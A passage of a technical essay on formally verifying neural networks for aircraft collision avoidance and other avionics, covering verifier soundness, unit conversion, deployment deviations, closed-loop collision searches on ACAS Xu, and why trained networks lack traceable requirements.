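Robustness around known examples covers little, even as a substitute for correctness on images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach "data as specification" and tests it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The neighbourhoods that a verifier could prove robust around the training images contained none of the test images. In one example, a test image of a 1 was 0.53 away from the nearest training image, measured as the largest difference in any pixel. Changing that training image by only 0.2 made the network read it as an 8, so no provable neighbourhood around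 it could be large enough to reach the test image.

Geng and colleagues propose describing a digit by the hidden units that are switched on or off for most of its training images. They prove that the network classifies every input with that pattern as that digit. Such patterns covered up to 84 percent of the test images. But the pattern comes from the network being verified, so it may contain the network's mistakes. The verified pattern for 1 also matched a test image labeled 7. Geng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the data can be imperfect, but the proof can't show whether the label or the network is right.

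### Verifiers in 2026

Current tools are much faster than Reluplex, which took from seconds to days on the original checks and never finished some of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 186 ACAS Xu checks, each limited to 116 seconds so that they all fit into six hours. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute upper and lower bounds for the units layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

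The competition also includes much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled about 95 percent of 60,000 robustness checks, within 1,000 seconds each, on image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, a new one called vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

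φ2 is still in the ACAS Xu benchmark, now on all 45 networks. A tool earns ten points for finding a violation and ten for a correct proof. That is a fair way to compare solvers, but a high score on the benchmark is no evidence that the networks are safe.

### Errors in the verifier

DO-333 accepts only sound analyses, but programming errors or rounding can make a neural network verifier unsound. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error at intervals and recomputed its equations when the error was too large. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found floating-point inputs that violate properties verifiers had "proved" for real numbers, and others who built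 networks with backdoors that such verifiers can't detect.

Competition organisers check for unsound tools by setting problems whose answers they already know. One benchmark converts 100 logic puzzles into networks, half with a solution and half without. Another contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues also describe a flaw in the earlier rules, which allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet the limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that proved the property.

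A more general remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. When the verifier splits a problem into cases, the proof has to show that each case is impossible. For linear constraints, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction is enough. Take the constraints x ≤ 1, y = x and y ≥ 2. Subtracting the first from the last gives y − x ≥ 1, but the equation makes y − x zero. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, or on whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier.

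Marabou, a later verifier that also builds on the simplex method, can produce such proofs. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle affect the check too. Researchers have therefore written another checker in Imandra, a language in which they can also prove the checker correct. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, this checker uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly.

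Proof size is another obstacle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing unneeded steps, which shortened proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. Verifiers also have to switch off some of their optimisations when they produce proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses one such optimisation, in which the verifier analyses a smaller, approximate network. One part of the proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other shows that the approximation covers everything the original can do.

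These proofs don't yet fit easily into proofs about whole systems. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) brings results about networks into general theorem provers, but leaves importing the solver's proof for future work. Until that is done, anyone using the result in a larger proof has to trust the solver.

### From feet and radians to network inputs

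Networks learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so developers rescale distances, angles and speeds before training. The verifier works with the rescaled numbers, so an error in the conversion can change which property is proved while the proof remains valid. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the network with proofs about the surrounding system.

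They demonstrate their remedy, the specification language Vehicle, on a simulated car in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, and the car's position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. A neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. For the car to stay on the road, the network needs the following property: if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

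−1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25.

The network's inputs are not in metres. A function maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, so the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. After the same conversion, and with x₀ and x₁ for the two rescaled readings, the verifier has to search for a case in which

16x₀ − 8x₁ + output ≤ 2.75, or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + output ≥ 5.25.

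Few reviewers would recognise the original limits of ±1.25 in these numbers, or notice if one of them were wrong. In Vehicle, an engineer writes the property in metres, together with the conversion, and a compiler generates the queries for Marabou. An expert on cars can then review the property without knowing how the network represents it. The compiler also exports the property to the theorem prover Agda, where Daggitt and colleagues proved that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road, as long as the wind and the sensor behave as assumed.

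ACAS Xu has the same problem. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) points out that engineers describe φ1 in physical units, while the files given to Marabou contain rescaled values. CAISAR, another specification platform, lets engineers state φ1 in physical units and adds the conversion to the network, so the verifier analyses both together.

VNN-LIB, the usual file format for properties and the one used in the competition, also made mistakes possible. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its first version had no formally defined syntax or meaning. Engineers had to negate their properties by hand. A one-line robustness property for small images could take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, which nobody is likely to review carefully. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can express relations between several networks. Every benchmark in the competition's main track is now available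 in the new format.

### From the analysed network to the deployed one

A verifier usually analyses a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, but the aircraft would run code generated from such a file, on particular hardware. Floating-point addition can give slightly different results depending on the order of the additions, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX doesn't specify the order. Developers of conventional avionics can use a verified compiler such as CompCert to narrow the equivalent gap between source code and the program that runs. Neural networks go through more translations, most of them unverified.

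In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues from Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA ask how closely a deployed network must match the trained one. One option is to reproduce every bit, which requires fixing the number format, the order of operations and the processor's rounding behaviour. They propose a less demanding option, in which engineers set limits for the network's accuracy, calculate how much deviation those limits allow, and check that the deployed version stays within it.

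They tried this on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. The allowed deviations were 0.008 and 0.015. On an embedded processor, the largest deviation was less than a millionth. Among low-precision number formats, 10-bit and 12-bit integers exceeded the limit for both networks, and 14-bit integers exceeded it only for the loads network.

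This preserves average accuracy on a test set, which is a weaker guarantee than a proved property. Valot and colleagues measured the deviations on 4,288 samples for one network and 2,000 for the other, and leave a proof covering all inputs to future work. For a property like φ3, engineers would need such a proof, and the property itself would need some margin. If deployment can change each score by at most ε, the gap between the score for clear of conflict and the best score for a turn can shrink by up to 2ε. φ3 only requires some gap, however small, so it might hold for the analysed network and fail on the aircraft. If the verifier proved a gap of more than 2ε throughout the region, the property would still hold on the aircraft.

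### Reviewing the property

φ2 would still have been the wrong property even if an exact checker had confirmed every result about it, a compiler had converted the units correctly, and the deployed networks had matched the analysed ones bit for bit. These safeguards make it more certain whether the network on the aircraft satisfies the formula, but none of them checks whether the formula expresses what it was meant to express.

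A formula can also change under a familiar label. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property P2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark as requiring that clear of conflict not be the *best* action, whereas φ2 in the 2017 paper requires that it not be the *worst*. With φ2's original input limits, the newer wording would require the aircraft to turn for a slow intruder more than nine miles away. As AI makes machine-checked proofs easier to produce, reviewing the statement that was proved becomes a larger share of the work.

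## From properties of the network to avoiding a collision

Engineers could repair φ3, the property about an intruder directly ahead, by widening its range of distances and adding the headings it leaves out. A proof of the repaired version would still cover only one pass through the network. Avoiding a collision takes many passes, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next inputs.

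### One advisory and a whole encounter

A statement about one pass is an open-loop property. For a network N, it has the form

for every input s that meets condition P, the advisory N(s) meets condition Q.

A closed-loop property also needs a model of how the aircraft move. If F gives the state one second after an advisory, then

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, N(sₜ)),

and the property is that, from every permitted starting state s₀, no later state sₜ is a near mid-air collision. In the ACAS Xu studies, this means a horizontal separation under 500 feet with vertical separation lost. In Jackson's scheme, F is part of W, the assumptions about the world. An open-loop proof doesn't use F at all.

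An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Two aircraft at the same altitude fly straight towards each other, 12,000 feet apart, each at 600 feet per second. They will meet in ten seconds unless one of them turns, and the intruder holds its course. Suppose the property is "always turn when the intruder is ahead". One controller obeys it by turning left at 3 degrees per second for one second, right for the next, and so on. The aircraft's heading swings between its original course and 3 degrees to the left, so each second it moves sideways by

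600 × (1 − cos 3°) / 0.0524 ≈ 15.7 feet,

where 0.0524 is the turn rate in radians per second. After ten seconds it has moved about 157 feet, and the result is a near mid-air collision. A controller that turned left the whole time would have moved about 1,500 feet. Both controllers turn at every step, so the property is true of both.

The ACAS Xu networks are unlikely to alternate like this, because they favour repeating the previous advisory. But the published bounds of φ3 lead to a similar result. Even from the greatest distance and at the lowest speeds it covers, the aircraft meet after 1,800 / (980 + 960) ≈ 0.93 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about

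½ × 980 × 0.0524 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet.

At higher speeds there is less time, and the movement is even smaller. To gain 500 feet at these speeds, the aircraft would have to start a strong turn when the intruder was about 8,600 feet away.

φ3 allows the intruder to be slightly to one side and slightly off a head-on course, but two aircraft that fly straight on from anywhere in the region still pass within about 150 feet of each other. If they are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision follows whatever the network advises. If they will keep their vertical separation for another five seconds or more, they pass each other well before losing it, and they don't need the turn. The proof of φ3 on 42 networks does rule out a glaring mistake, but in almost none of the encounters it covers does the outcome depend on the advisory.

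### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property for all 45 networks together. They made assumptions that favour the system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed. The intruder flies straight, and the aircraft carrying the system follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The sensors have no error, and "clear of conflict" means flying straight on. These assumptions weaken a proof of safety, since real flights may not meet them. But the system should at least be safe under such favourable conditions, so a collision is stronger evidence against it.

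The two aircraft's speeds, positions and headings can all vary, so there are too many starting states to follow forwards one by one. Bak and Tran instead worked backwards from near mid-air collisions to see whether any could have developed from a permitted starting state, in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and so beyond the system's range.

They also made the system easier to analyse by having it round the positions, speeds and heading to the nearest values on a grid before each run of the network. All the states in one grid cell then receive the same advisory, which a computer can find by running the network once. There is no need to analyse the 300 ReLU units, so the method works for a network of any size or type. But the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the method suits only controllers with few inputs.

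Each search starts with a small set of near-collision states and the advisory that was in force. The program calculates exactly which states, one second earlier, would have led there under that advisory. It then runs the networks on the grid cells that overlap those states, trying each of the five possible earlier advisories, and discards the cells where the network would have given a different advisory. It repeats this with whatever is left. If nothing is left, that set of collisions can't happen. If the search reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision.

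For the first attempt, the grid spacing was 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The number of sets to start from was

4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 vertical cases = 1,267,200.

The vertical cases are that the aircraft stay at the same altitude or that they are losing vertical separation.

A path to a collision in the rounded system may not exist in the original one, where the networks receive slightly different inputs. So Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks. If no collision occurred, they made the grid finer and searched again. They prove that this procedure eventually ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

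### Collisions in the prototype networks

Finding a path usually took less than a minute, and the first paths found also led to near mid-air collisions when replayed on the original networks. In one, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system orders a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and less than a minute later the two are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so it can act earlier, or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

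The tail chase is more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, nearly ten times as fast as the aircraft ahead, which has already moved clear of the intruder's path. Based on the published starting state, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system commands a right turn when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away and keeps the aircraft turning for nearly a minute. The aircraft turns almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the separation falls to 254 feet.

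Every advisory in that sequence is a turn rather than "clear of conflict" while an intruder is approaching. A property modelled on φ3, which requires only some turn, would therefore hold at each step. To find the fault, an engineer has to trace the aircraft's path over the whole sequence.

The tail chase also shows a weakness in a common way of evaluating these systems, in which designers simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the numbers of near mid-air collisions. A system can greatly reduce the total while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

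The networks Bak and Tran tested were an early prototype, not the system that the later ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, specifies. The two collisions above involve a very slow aircraft and an intruder flying at about the speed of sound. Such an encounter would be rare, although both speeds were within the ranges the networks were trained for. Because Bak and Tran didn't test the lookup table behind the networks, their results don't show whether the faults came from compressing the table or were already in it.

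### A proof for fast aircraft

Because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, spaced at 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This time no search reached a permitted starting state. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

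The proof covers every intruder speed from 0 to 1,200 feet per second and every direction of approach, far more of the input space than φ3 does. But it applies to the system with rounded inputs, and the original networks could still give a different advisory for a state between grid points. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft so that the proof applies to the system that flies, though performance would be slightly worse. Bak and Tran think this could make the approach attractive for certification.

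The speed range is a larger restriction. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is nearly 600 knots, which few unmanned aircraft can reach. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, when the controller runs. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot danger zone within half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The gap between checks doesn't affect the collisions they found.

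The proof also had little margin. For aircraft speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found that the original networks allowed a collision. It occurred with the aircraft flying at 964 feet per second and the vertical separation due to run out 75 seconds later. The aircraft ended up 498.5 feet apart, just close enough to count as a collision. The plotted paths suggest that the aircraft would have avoided the collision if the system hadn't kept ordering a right turn in the last few seconds.

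Limiting the intruder's speed instead didn't make the system safe. In one collision the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The network's input for that direction can be either −π or π, so it jumped from one end of its range to the other although the intruder's position had hardly changed. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. The headings missing from φ3 also lie where the angle jumps between π and −π.

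### What 1.5 million simulations would find

The engineers simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 10⁻⁴. This estimate doesn't separate near collisions caused by the noise from those caused by the system itself. Bak and Tran therefore ran simulations under their own ideal assumptions, choosing the starting states evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of the two vertical cases.

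With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions on average. So a single batch would probably have been enough to show that the system was unsafe. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, the average was only 0.07 per batch, because the altitudes also have to coincide at the right moment. The simulations also missed the less extreme speeds:

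| | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own speed in a collision, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder in a collision, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed in a collision, losing vertical separation | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The search shows that the system is not safe for every aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second, although the simulations alone might have led an engineer to conclude that it was.

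Random simulations are still useful for checking how often such encounters occur. If starting states were evenly distributed, about one same-altitude encounter in 88,000 would end in a collision. Real traffic isn't evenly distributed, so this figure is not an accident rate. It does show that failures can be rare enough for a system to look safe in tests even though the statement "no collision occurs" is false.

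### Other closed-loop studies

Some researchers have proved the original networks safe without rounding, but for fewer encounters. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues examined ten scenarios with both aircraft at the same altitude, which involve only five of the 45 networks. Unlike the regions for the open-loop properties, all ten scenarios start with the aircraft on a collision course. Two tools calculated every position the aircraft could reach from a limited set of starting positions around each scenario. The aircraft stayed safely apart in all ten.

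This doesn't conflict with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because the two studies cover different starting states. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that their ten scenarios aren't meant to cover the whole range, so it would be wrong to write that "closed-loop analysis proved the ACAS Xu networks safe." A report of a closed-loop result needs to include the starting states, just as a report of an open-loop result needs to include the input bounds.

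In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer covered more encounters with a simpler system, HorizontalCAS, which is open-source and modelled on early ACAS Xu prototypes. It has fewer networks, each with half as many units per layer, and both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second. According to Bak and Tran, the analysis could prove safety in some cases but took 227 hours of processor time. At the same fixed speeds, their method took about a minute to prove that the larger ACAS Xu networks are safe with rounded inputs. The ACAS Xu networks are therefore safe at one pair of speeds and unsafe at others, at least when their inputs are rounded.

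### Deriving the property from the aircraft's motion

An open-loop property can imply that aircraft stay apart if engineers derive it from a model of how the aircraft move. In 2015, two years before the proofs about φ3, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues analysed the ACAS X lookup tables, rather than neural networks, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They looked for regions in which following an advisory could not lead to a collision. They proved that a set of rules for choosing advisories was safe, and showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was not. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it would be interesting to combine these regions with their own solver.

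Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a general way to do this. They illustrate it with a car following another car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses its acceleration once a second. To stop closing, it needs

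10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

If the gap is 15 metres, the car can still avoid a collision, but it must not coast. After a second of coasting, the gap would be 5 metres, and the car would still need 10 to brake. It may coast only if the gap is more than 20 metres.

Engineers use reasoning like this to write two formulas. The first describes the safe states, here those where the gap is longer than the braking distance. The second describes which actions are allowed in each state. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that an allowed action always leads from one safe state to another. If the car starts in a safe state and always takes an allowed action, it therefore stays safe however long the journey lasts. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can handle programs together with the differential equations for a physical system.

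The controller in this proof isn't a neural network. It is a set of rules that usually permits several actions, which leaves a network free to choose the most comfortable or economical one. For a network N, the engineers then only have to prove that

for every state s, if s is safe, then N(s) is allowed in s.

This is an open-loop property, because it concerns a single pass through the network. But unlike φ3, it has been proved sufficient. In the head-on example above, such a property would forbid a late change from left to right, since the aircraft would no longer have time to get 500 feet clear.

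The resulting conditions are more complicated than those in the ten ACAS Xu properties. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but the fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. So Teuber and colleagues replace each curved boundary with straight pieces that enclose it, then give the linear problems to a standard verifier. The straight pieces can produce false alarms, so a second solver checks each possible violation against the exact formula.

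### Results for vertical advisories

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for a vertical collision-avoidance system, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. These are also research networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 units. The allowed actions came from Jeannin and colleagues' rules. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and between 6 and 40 seconds from a near mid-air collision.

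Of the eight networks, one for each previous advisory, only the two for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. In one example of a violation, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then reverses this to a descent at the same rate. An avoidable near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The analysis took between about 17 minutes and five and a half hours per network. For each unsafe network, it also produced a complete list of the regions containing violations, which numbered from 5,259 to 49,428. Developers could use the list to retrain the network or to decide where another controller should take over.

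The two successful proofs also have a gap, because the researchers, like Jeannin and colleagues, ignored "clear of conflict" advisories. They proved that the networks' other advisories never lead to a collision from a safe starting state, so a network that always output "clear of conflict" would pass. φ3 has the opposite weakness, since any turn advisory satisfies it. In a less exhaustive search, even the two networks proved safe failed when the intruder was climbing or descending.

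The method can prove safety for an unlimited time, which methods that follow an aircraft forward in time usually can't. But someone has to find a set of safe states and prove that the allowed actions keep the system within it. Researchers had already done much of this work for collision avoidance and car following, but finding the safe states for a new kind of system could be harder than verifying the network.

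Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to an airship controller they had trained. The controller performed very well in tests with random winds, but they proved that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because certain unlikely changes in the wind could make it fail.

### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Most closed-loop tools calculate forwards. They start with a set of possible states, compute a set that contains every state the system could be in at the next step, and repeat. The computed set is normally too large, because an exact one would be too complicated to store. Suppose that the further left an aircraft is, the further left it is heading. If the tool keeps only separate ranges for position and heading, it adds aircraft that are on the left but heading right. These impossible aircraft produce more impossible positions at the next step, until the computed set includes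 a collision that could never happen. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of an automatic drug-delivery system, says that forward methods can establish safety only for a limited time because these errors grow.

Tools that encode the network and the motion as one large optimisation problem keep more of these connections, but they can't handle large networks. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to combine the advantages of both. Their program, CLIPPER, joins copies of the network and the equations of motion for all the time steps into one large graph, then analyses it much as α,β-CROWN analyses a single network. When CLIPPER has to split the problem, it can also divide the range of a physical quantity such as speed. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but still describe scalability as the central obstacle for networks and motion as complex as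 those in real applications.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward calculations. Its backward sets are deliberately too small, so they contain only states that lead to the target. This also improved performance, although the backward search differs from Bak and Tran's, which depends on rounding the inputs.

The ACAS Xu networks remain a difficult case. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed a series of closed-loop problems that starts with uncertainty about one quantity, such as the intruder's position, and ends with the full range of positions, headings and speeds. They believed the tools of the time could not solve the last problem. The ACAS Xu checks in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe are all still open-loop.

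A different approach is to ensure only that the network reproduces the lookup table, without proving anything about collisions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart. They run the trained network on every entry in the original table and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In the best designs, the networks reproduce at least 97 percent of the entries, and the small table corrects the rest. The combined system is nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

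This guarantees agreement with the table at every grid point, but not at states between them. It removes compression errors but leaves any faults in the table. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification. Boniol and colleagues found entries in the ACAS Xu tables that violate some of the engineers' own properties, so someone would still have to show that following the table keeps aircraft apart.

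### Intruders that turn, inexact sensors and slow pilots

The closed-loop property is much closer to the intended one than φ3, but it depends on the model of the world. In Bak and Tran's model, the intruder flies straight. Against such an intruder, a steady left turn gains about 1,500 feet in the invented head-on encounter. But if the intruder turns to its own right at the same rate, both aircraft move to the same side and meet there. Real systems can reduce this danger by coordinating advisories, as TCAS does, but the other aircraft must carry compatible equipment and its pilot must comply.

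Collisions become much more common when the intruder turns, even if it isn't trying to cause one. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million simulations with random positions, headings and speeds at the same altitude. With a straight-flying intruder, about 8 encounters in a million ended in a collision. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, the number rose to between about 410 and 600, depending on the direction and rate of the turn. No system can be safe against every possible intruder, since a faster aircraft that keeps turning towards its target will eventually catch it. Engineers therefore have to decide which manoeuvres the system must withstand, and that decision is part of the requirement.

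Sensor errors matter most where a small change in the inputs changes the advisory. In the collision with the slow intruder, the advisory reversed as the intruder passed directly behind. With an inexact sensor, the measured direction could jump between −π and π while the intruder stayed almost still. Julian and Kochenderfer's method for HorizontalCAS can relax these assumptions by including sensor errors, inexact turns and a delay in the pilot's response, but both speeds were fixed in their study.

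ACAS Xu sends its advisories to a remote pilot, who must notice and follow them. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft needs nearly six of the ten seconds to move 500 feet sideways. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft moves only about 390 feet, and a controller that was safe under Bak and Tran's assumptions produces a near mid-air collision. Boeing's assessment of MCAS also depended on pilots responding promptly. Sheikhi and Bak propose future tests with delays of up to a quarter of a second, which is realistic for an automatic system but much too short for a person.

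## Why a trained network lacks the usual chain of requirements

In conventional avionics software, developers can trace almost every line of code to a requirement. Nobody writes requirements for the individual parts of a neural network, so the properties that researchers checked on the ACAS Xu networks came from engineers' expectations or from models of how aircraft move. Without such requirements, engineers have more trouble finding unwanted behaviour and deciding what a proof should establish.

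### From requirements to weights

Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, notes that under DO-178C, code without a requirement counts against an applicant even if it works correctly. A trained network has something at each of the same levels, but the links between them are different:

| Level | Conventional avionics software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | What the software shall do for stated inputs | Often a limit on the average error within a stated range of conditions |
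| Low-level requirements | Statements from which a programmer writes code | Training data and a training objective |
| Implementation | Source code, each part with its own requirement | Weights, which trace to the data and the objective only as a whole |
| Search for unwanted behaviour | Coverage, dataflow analysis and reading the code | Tests of the whole network, or proofs of chosen properties |

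The training objective is the quantity that the optimisation procedure tries to make small, such as the average error over the training examples.

The stray branch in the fuel software closes a valve whenever the aircraft is on the ground. Suppose developers replace the program with a network trained on records from aircraft in service. If the valve happened to be closed on the ground in all those records, the network may learn the same rule. A reviewer would find no branch for it, because the rule is the joint effect of thousands of weights, most of which also affect what the network does in flight. A developer can explain where any weight came from by pointing to the data, the objective and the training run, but would give the same explanation for every weight.

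Structural coverage would expose the branch in ordinary code, but it works poorly for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) consider modified condition/decision coverage, the stricter measure for Level A. If the units apply a smooth function, the code contains no decisions, and one test is again enough. If the units are ReLUs, each one is a decision, and Cheng and colleagues call the measure intractable because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

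That probably overstates the difficulty, since the measure requires each unit to be on in one test and off in another, not every combination of units. But meeting it would reveal little. If no test reaches a branch that checks whether the aircraft is on the ground, an engineer can say which requirement is missing, but no engineer can do so when the 27th unit never switches on.

Dataflow analysis has a similar problem, because in a typical network every input can influence every output. Developers can leave out an input, such as the signal that the aircraft is on the ground, but the network might still detect that condition from an airspeed of zero.

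Cheng and colleagues suggested tracing individual units to recognisable features of the situation instead, but only partly achieved this. Nine years later, Paul, Prince and colleagues still concluded in the FAA-sponsored research report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) that engineers can't always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements.

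A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs of such networks are neither random nor unpredictable. Engineers can repeat any test, but they have no written requirement that explains the result. Zietsman attributes the breakdown of traceability to AI systems being non-deterministic, but that explanation fits chatbots that choose their words partly at random better than it fits these networks.

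### What training rewards

A programmer can notice an absurd requirement. Someone told to write code that closes the fuel valve when the feeder tank runs low would probably ask whether the author meant "open". This informal check is far from reliable, since programmers implemented MCAS and the TCAS reversal rule as specified. If the same valve mistake gets into the training examples for a network, training adjusts the weights until the network closes the valve, and the better the training works, the more reliably it does so. Engineers can look for absurdities in training data too, but a data set may contain far more examples than anyone will read.

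The objective can also contain choices that nobody made deliberately. Paul and colleagues study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. From each camera image of the runway, a network estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the side of the centreline and how many degrees its heading differs from the runway's. The network's developers, in earlier research, used about 179,000 images from a flight simulator and minimised the combined squared error of the two outputs. An error of 2 metres therefore counts as much as an error of 2 degrees. Which error is more dangerous depends on the aircraft's speed and the runway's width, and the objective includes neither.

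An average can also hide poor performance in some conditions. Night images made up a quarter of the training data, but on test images the network's squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. No requirement called for this difference. Night images are probably harder, and training only had to reduce the average error across all images.

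Even carefully chosen data doesn't fully determine what a network will do. Cheng and colleagues examined networks that suggest manoeuvres to a self-driving car on a motorway. The networks should never suggest a fast move to the left while another car is there, and the researchers first confirmed that the training data contained no such move. They then trained networks of different sizes on the same data and used a verifier to compute the fastest leftward movement that each could suggest in that situation. For five of the networks, that speed ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. To the researchers' surprise, not all the networks met the safety requirement.

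### Functions that are hard to specify

Developers often choose machine learning because they can't write the function down. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. But a formal proof needs a written specification, and this is often least complete where developers have the best reason to use a neural network.

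This circularity doesn't affect every network. Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to replace a lookup table and save memory, and the table gives a reference answer for each of its entries. Collins Aerospace used a small network to replace an algorithm that needs a lot of computation in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests altitudes to pilots. In such cases, engineers can compare the network with the original at as many points as they like, but they still have to decide whether the original is right.

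A network that finds runways in camera images has no such original. An engineer might want to prove that

for every image x that shows the runway at angle θ, the estimate N(x) is within 1° of θ.

The second half of this is easy to formalise, but the first half isn't, because nobody has a formula over pixel values that defines "shows the runway at angle θ". Such a formula would have to cover wet runways, worn markings and runways half covered by snow, and exclude taxiways and straight roads. Anyone who could write it could use it instead of the network to find runways.

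To analyse the runway network with the verifier Marabou, its developers reduced each image to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. This makes the verifier's search much easier, but it still doesn't define which sets of 128 numbers represent a runway.

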